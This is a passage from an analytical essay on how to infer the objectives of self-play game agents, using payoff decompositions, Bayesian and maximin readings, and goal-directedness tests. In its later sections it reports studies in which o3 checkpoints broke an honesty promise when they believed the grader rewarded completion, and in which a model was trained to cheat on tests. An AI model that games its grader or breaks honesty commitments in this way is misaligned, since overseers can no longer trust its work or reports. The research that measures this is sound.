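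a_ij = (r_i − r_j) + c_ij.

The difference in ratings, r_i − r_j, is the transitive part. The remainder, c_ij, is the cyclic part, and it averages zero for each strategy. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, the ratings are 1/3 for Rock, 0 for Paper and −1/3 for Scissors.

| Pairing | Payoff to the first move | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock against Paper | −1 | 1/3 | −4/3 |
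| Paper against Scissors | −1 | 1/3 | −4/3 |
| Scissors against Rock | −2 | −2/3 | −4/3 |

The cyclic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with every win worth 4/3. It accounts for 8/9 of the sum of the squared payoffs, so ratings leave out most of this game. Rock has a higher rating than Paper, although Paper beats Rock every time.

One first has to make a table of win rates antisymmetric. Hernandez and colleagues subtract 1/2 from each win rate. Balduzzi and colleagues instead take the logarithm of the odds, which matches the Elo formula. They also extended Elo by giving each player extra numbers that describe the cyclic part. Two per player are enough for rock-paper-scissors, but larger games may need more.

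In a game without a cyclic part, the choice among the first three descriptions hardly matters, because the strongest policy beats every weaker one, has the best average result against any population and can't be exploited. The opponent also doesn't affect the direction of improvement, so even a record of past responses would look as if it came from an agent with a fixed objective. Disagreement about the agent's objective matters to the extent that the game is cyclic or training stops short of the strongest policy.

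In AlphaStar's league, cycles were very rare among the main agents but far more common once exploiters were included. A rating therefore describes the main agents' progress fairly well but can be misleading for an exploiter.

Suppose an exploiter beats the main agent in 80% of games, the main agent beats an older league player in 95%, and the older player beats the exploiter in 70%. If each player's rating is its average win rate against all three players minus 1/2, with self-play counted as 1/2, the main agent is rated 0.050, the exploiter 0.033 and the older player −0.083. The difference in ratings implies that the main agent wins about 52% of its games against the exploiter, but it wins only 20%.

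It is reasonable to say that AlphaStar's main agents became stronger, because strength nearly determines the results between them. Their ratings don't establish that they became unexploitable. That depends on an agent's result against its worst opponent, which can depend mostly on the cyclic part of the payoffs, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### A constant reward with changing opponents

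One can defend the simplest description on the grounds that the reward for winning never changes. Vinyals and colleagues did not discount AlphaStar's reward over time, so that it would "accurately reflect the true goal of winning games". On this view, every agent in the league has the same coherent objective, and the sampling rule only determines each agent's beliefs about its opponent.

A player who wants to win and believes that each opponent b will appear with probability q(b) should choose the policy π that maximises Σ q(b) · u(π, b). A best response to the mixture q maximises the same sum, which supports reading q as the agent's Bayesian prior, its belief about which opponent it will face before the game supplies any evidence.

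This reading also explains how main agents and exploiters can behave so differently. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the three types of agent differ only in which opponents they face, when training saves a copy of them, and how likely they are to be reset. A main exploiter then plays as if it wants to win and is certain it will face a current main agent, so we needn't also attribute to it a wish to expose weaknesses.

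Fictitious play fits the same account. Suppose a player believes that the opponent draws every move from one fixed but unknown distribution, and starts with almost no opinion about that distribution. After seeing 20 Rocks, 50 Papers and 30 Scissors, the player should expect Paper next with a probability of about 50%. In fictitious play, the player's next move is a best response to that forecast. The forecast is poor when the opponent is also learning, but the player's wish to win is consistent.

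Maximin seems harder to fit in, because it uses no probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it as a rule for decisions in which one has no basis for a prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a more general rule for people who dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A decision-maker considers a set C of priors and chooses

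arg max over π of min over q in C of Σ q(b) · u(π, b).

The objective is ordinary expected utility if C contains a single prior, and maximin if C contains every distribution over the pool. OpenAI Five's objective lies between the two in the ideal case where its sampler finds the hardest past versions. C is then the set of all priors that give the latest copy 80% probability and distribute the other 20% over past versions in any way.

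By the minimax theorem, a maximin player can also be described as an expected-utility maximiser. When players may mix freely, the maximin policy is a best response to a "least favourable" prior, the one that makes the player's best achievable expected payoff as low as possible. For the pool of Rock and Paper, that prior is Rock 1/4, Paper 3/4. Against it, Paper and Scissors each earn 1/4 on average and Rock loses 3/4, so the maximin policy of Paper 3/4, Scissors 1/4 also earns 1/4 and is a best response.

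However, always playing Paper or always playing Scissors earns just as much against this prior as the maximin policy does. Someone who only maximised expected payoff would therefore have no reason to mix in the maximin proportions, whereas someone who wanted the guarantee would. The prior can justify the maximin policy after the fact, but nobody could have used it to predict that policy.

The reply also explains why the lack of a potential function doesn't rule out a steady aim. A chess player may keep wanting to win for a whole career, even if every rival improves just as fast and the player's results never get better. The potential-function test refutes a different claim, that training against the latest copy gradually optimises some fixed score for policies.

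Sampling weights are strange if read as beliefs about which opponents the agent will face. Under AlphaStar's prioritised sampling, an opponent's weight falls when the agent learns to beat it, even though that opponent is no less likely to appear in a real match. A forecast shouldn't depend on the forecaster's own skill in this way. The weights make more sense as the designers' priorities for which failures to correct, or simply as a training plan.

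AlphaStar's training objective combines winning with a pull towards human play and an entropy term. If one infers the agent's aim from the whole objective, winning is only part of that aim.

During training, a value function predicts the outcome of the game, and the learning algorithm uses the prediction to judge actions. The deployed agent doesn't need this function. AlphaStar, for example, plays with 55 million of its 139 million weights. The remaining network may have learned some estimate of its chance of winning, but the training method doesn't require it to use one when choosing actions.

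### Cyclic results and cyclic preferences

Cycles in the results can look like evidence that an agent has no coherent aim, because cyclic preferences are a standard sign of irrationality in decision theory. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple would pay a little for each of three swaps and end up with the original fruit and less money.

A cycle of wins describes the results of matches between policies, not the player's preferences. A player who switches from Rock to Paper to Scissors as the opponent changes always prefers more points to fewer, and each switch is the correct response to the new opponent.

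If the player must choose before knowing the opponent, any single prior ranks the policies without a cycle. An even prior over the three moves puts Rock first and Scissors last, and a different prior may change the order.

Training against the latest copy resembles the three swaps in that the designers may spend resources on three rounds of training and end up with the policy they started with. That is a reason to change the training method, but not a reason to think that the policy at any one stage has inconsistent preferences over winning and losing.

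### Several aims for the same behaviour

A frozen policy is compatible with many combinations of aim, belief and decision rule. Suppose an agent in weighted rock-paper-scissors always plays Rock. At least four explanations fit every move it makes:

- It wants points and expects the three moves equally often.
- It considers only pure strategies, wants the best worst case, and breaks the tie between Rock and Paper in favour of Rock.
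- It wants to lose and expects the opponent to play Paper.
- It likes playing Rock and doesn't care about the score.

*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits an agent into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward function into a policy, π = p(R). An observer sees only π. Many pairs of p and R produce the same π, so the observer can't recover R without assuming something about p.

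Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function doesn't identify the agent's objective, because some absurd pairs are always about as simple as any other. In one, the agent is perfectly rational and is rewarded for doing whatever the policy does. In another, the agent tries to minimise its reward, and the reward function is the first one with its sign reversed. They were writing about human preferences, but the argument applies to any policy. To infer the objective from behaviour, an observer needs further assumptions, for instance that an agent prefers winning to losing.

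KataGo's moves alone don't show whether it loses to the ring attack because its aim differs slightly from winning or because it has a false belief about which stones are in danger. Most people would choose the false belief, because they assume that a program with KataGo's training is trying to win.

Knowing the reward a agent was trained on only partly narrows down its objective, because an agent can earn high reward while pursuing something that merely coincided with the reward in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but instead learned to run to the right through the level, which had led to the coin during training.

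Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about language models. According to the article, seeking reward is only one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training, and there is no special reason to expect it over the others. In self-play, "win the game" and "bring about the signal that records a win" are two such motivations, because under fixed rules they lead to the same moves against every opponent.

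### Unfamiliar opponents

Some tests can still narrow the choice, because the four descriptions make different predictions outside the training conditions. The most direct test is to play the agent against unfamiliar opponents. An agent that aims to win should look for a way to beat them, while an agent that is only a record of past responses may have no suitable response.

The agents in *FootsiesGym* drew against a passive opponent, which is evidence against a general aim of winning. The draws are consistent with an aim of being unexploitable, but also with agents repeating responses they learned in training, where the opponent usually attacked. To separate these two explanations, a tester would need passive opponents that leave an opening the agent can take without risk. An agent that aimed only to be unexploitable would be indifferent to the opening, so a preference for taking it would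 suggest that the agent also aims to win.

Losing to an unfamiliar opponent is weak evidence about an agent's objective, because an agent can aim to win and lack the skill. How its play changes over a series of games is better evidence. The poker agent *AlphaExploitem*, which adjusts to its opponents, came closer to the best possible winnings against players from its training pool than against new ones. Its ability to adjust therefore partly carried over to new opponents, so the objective attributed to it should lie somewhere between winning against anyone and winning against a particular population.

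An agent's prior over opponents is also easier to study if the agent has memory. Its opening move shows how it plays with no evidence about the opponent, and later moves show how it updates. This works only if the tester already assumes that the agent's objective is to score points, because an unusual opening could otherwise reflect an unusual objective rather than an unusual prior.

### A measure of goal-directedness

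MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a way to measure how well a given goal predicts an agent's behaviour. For a single decision with n actions, suppose that action a earns u(a) towards the goal. A player who pursues the goal with strength β, and is otherwise as random as possible, picks a with probability π_β(a) ∝ e^(β·u(a)). The score of a policy π is then

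max over β of Σ π(a) · ln π_β(a) + ln n.

The score is zero if the goal predicts the behaviour no better than random choice. It reaches its maximum, ln n, if the policy always takes the one best action. The method extends to long sequences of decisions and to sets of possible goals instead of a single one.

In weighted rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who picks each move equally often, always playing Rock gets the maximum score of ln 3, or about 1.10, for the goal of earning points. The equilibrium mixture gets zero because it earns no more against this opponent than uniformly random play would, so that goal doesn't help to predict it. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mixture, every policy scores zero, because all three moves earn the same.

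An unexploitable agent can therefore appear to have no goal by this measure. Its goal concerns the worst result of the whole policy, whereas the measure compares the payoffs of individual outcomes against a given opponent. A tester would have to choose the opponents carefully and report them with the score. Even a high score would not show which goal the agent has if several goals favour the same actions.

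### Tests that set two aims against each other

When two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, a tester can look for a case in which they conflict. Højmark and colleagues did this to find out whether a language model does what its users or developers want, or what it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. The two aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

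The researchers trained two copies of the same model on synthetic documents about the grader's preferences. Each copy had its own set of documents, and the two sets described opposite preferences. Both copies then did the same task. If their behaviour differed in the direction of the documents, the belief about the grader had influenced it. The researchers did not put the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise the test and act accordingly.

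In one task, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete its work. The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
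| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average over the run, while its choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

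The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted a replication on the open model Olmo 3, comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently in many ways, so the negative result doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce the effect.

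Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified set of inputs. It makes sense to limit claims about game-playing agents in the same way. The claim that an agent aims to win is clearer if it specifies the opponents and situations for which that aim predicts the agent's play.

Most self-play agents can't read documents, so a tester has to create the conflict in the game. OpenAI Five received more reward for destroying an enemy barracks early in a game than for winning it. A tester could put the agent in positions where it can either finish the game or keep collecting rewards, and see whether winning or reward better predicts its choices. For AlphaStar, the tester could assign a human build order that loses to the opponent's visible strategy, and observe when the agent abandons it.

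If the agent has memory, a tester could freeze the network and give two copies different records of earlier games, one suggesting a cautious opponent and the other a reckless one. If the agent aims for a high payoff, each copy should favour moves that earn more against the opponent its record suggests. If it aims only to guarantee a minimum payoff, the copies need not play differently. Retraining the copies against different opponents would be a worse test, because training would reward the new behaviour directly and could change the agent's habits even if it had no aim.

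### Varied training and varied opponents

More varied training exposes the agent to more cases in which two aims conflict, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that this is enough to remedy reward-seeking. A model that correctly anticipates the grader gets a high reward in every new environment, so training does not penalise it.

Recent theory predicts that variety can even encourage such strategies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make some traits of a model more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning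 dominant even if it starts out very rare.

A larger pool of opponents should favour general skills, such as scouting or managing resources well, over replies to particular players. Suppose an agent plays a million games, spread evenly over its pool. A trick that works against only one opponent can be rewarded in 100,000 games if the pool has ten opponents, but in only 1,000 if it has a thousand. A skill that helps against everyone is rewarded in all million games, whatever the size of the pool.

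Several differences limit the comparison. In a cyclic game, there may be no fixed strategy that beats every opponent, so a general strategy has to mix its moves or adapt during play. Prioritised sampling can also make a large pool act like a small one by giving nearly all the games to a single opponent. And variety didn't reliably produce general skills in AlphaStar, which rarely scouted its human opponents despite training in a large league.

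What the agent learns from a changing set of opponents may also depend on whether it can tell them apart. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers language models whose training switches between objectives. It describes "ecological generalists", conditional policies and strategy churn as three possible outcomes, depending partly on how distinguishable the training environments are. The plausible counterparts in self-play are an agent that finds one way of playing that does well against the whole pool, an agent that learns to recognise its opponent and select a matching reply, and an agent that keeps replacing one strategy with another, as in the cycles of latest-copy training. The second kind of agent could look as if it aimed to win against anyone until it met a player it could not classify.

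The prediction about reward-seeking carries over least to self-play. A language model's tasks have different graders, and a model can do well by working out what each one rewards. In StarCraft or Go, the same rules determine the winner of every game, so adding opponents creates no new conflict between winning and receiving the reward for a win. Varying the opponents can help show whether an agent's skill is general or tied to a certain population, but a designer would have to vary how the game is scored to learn whether the agent pursues the win or the reward.
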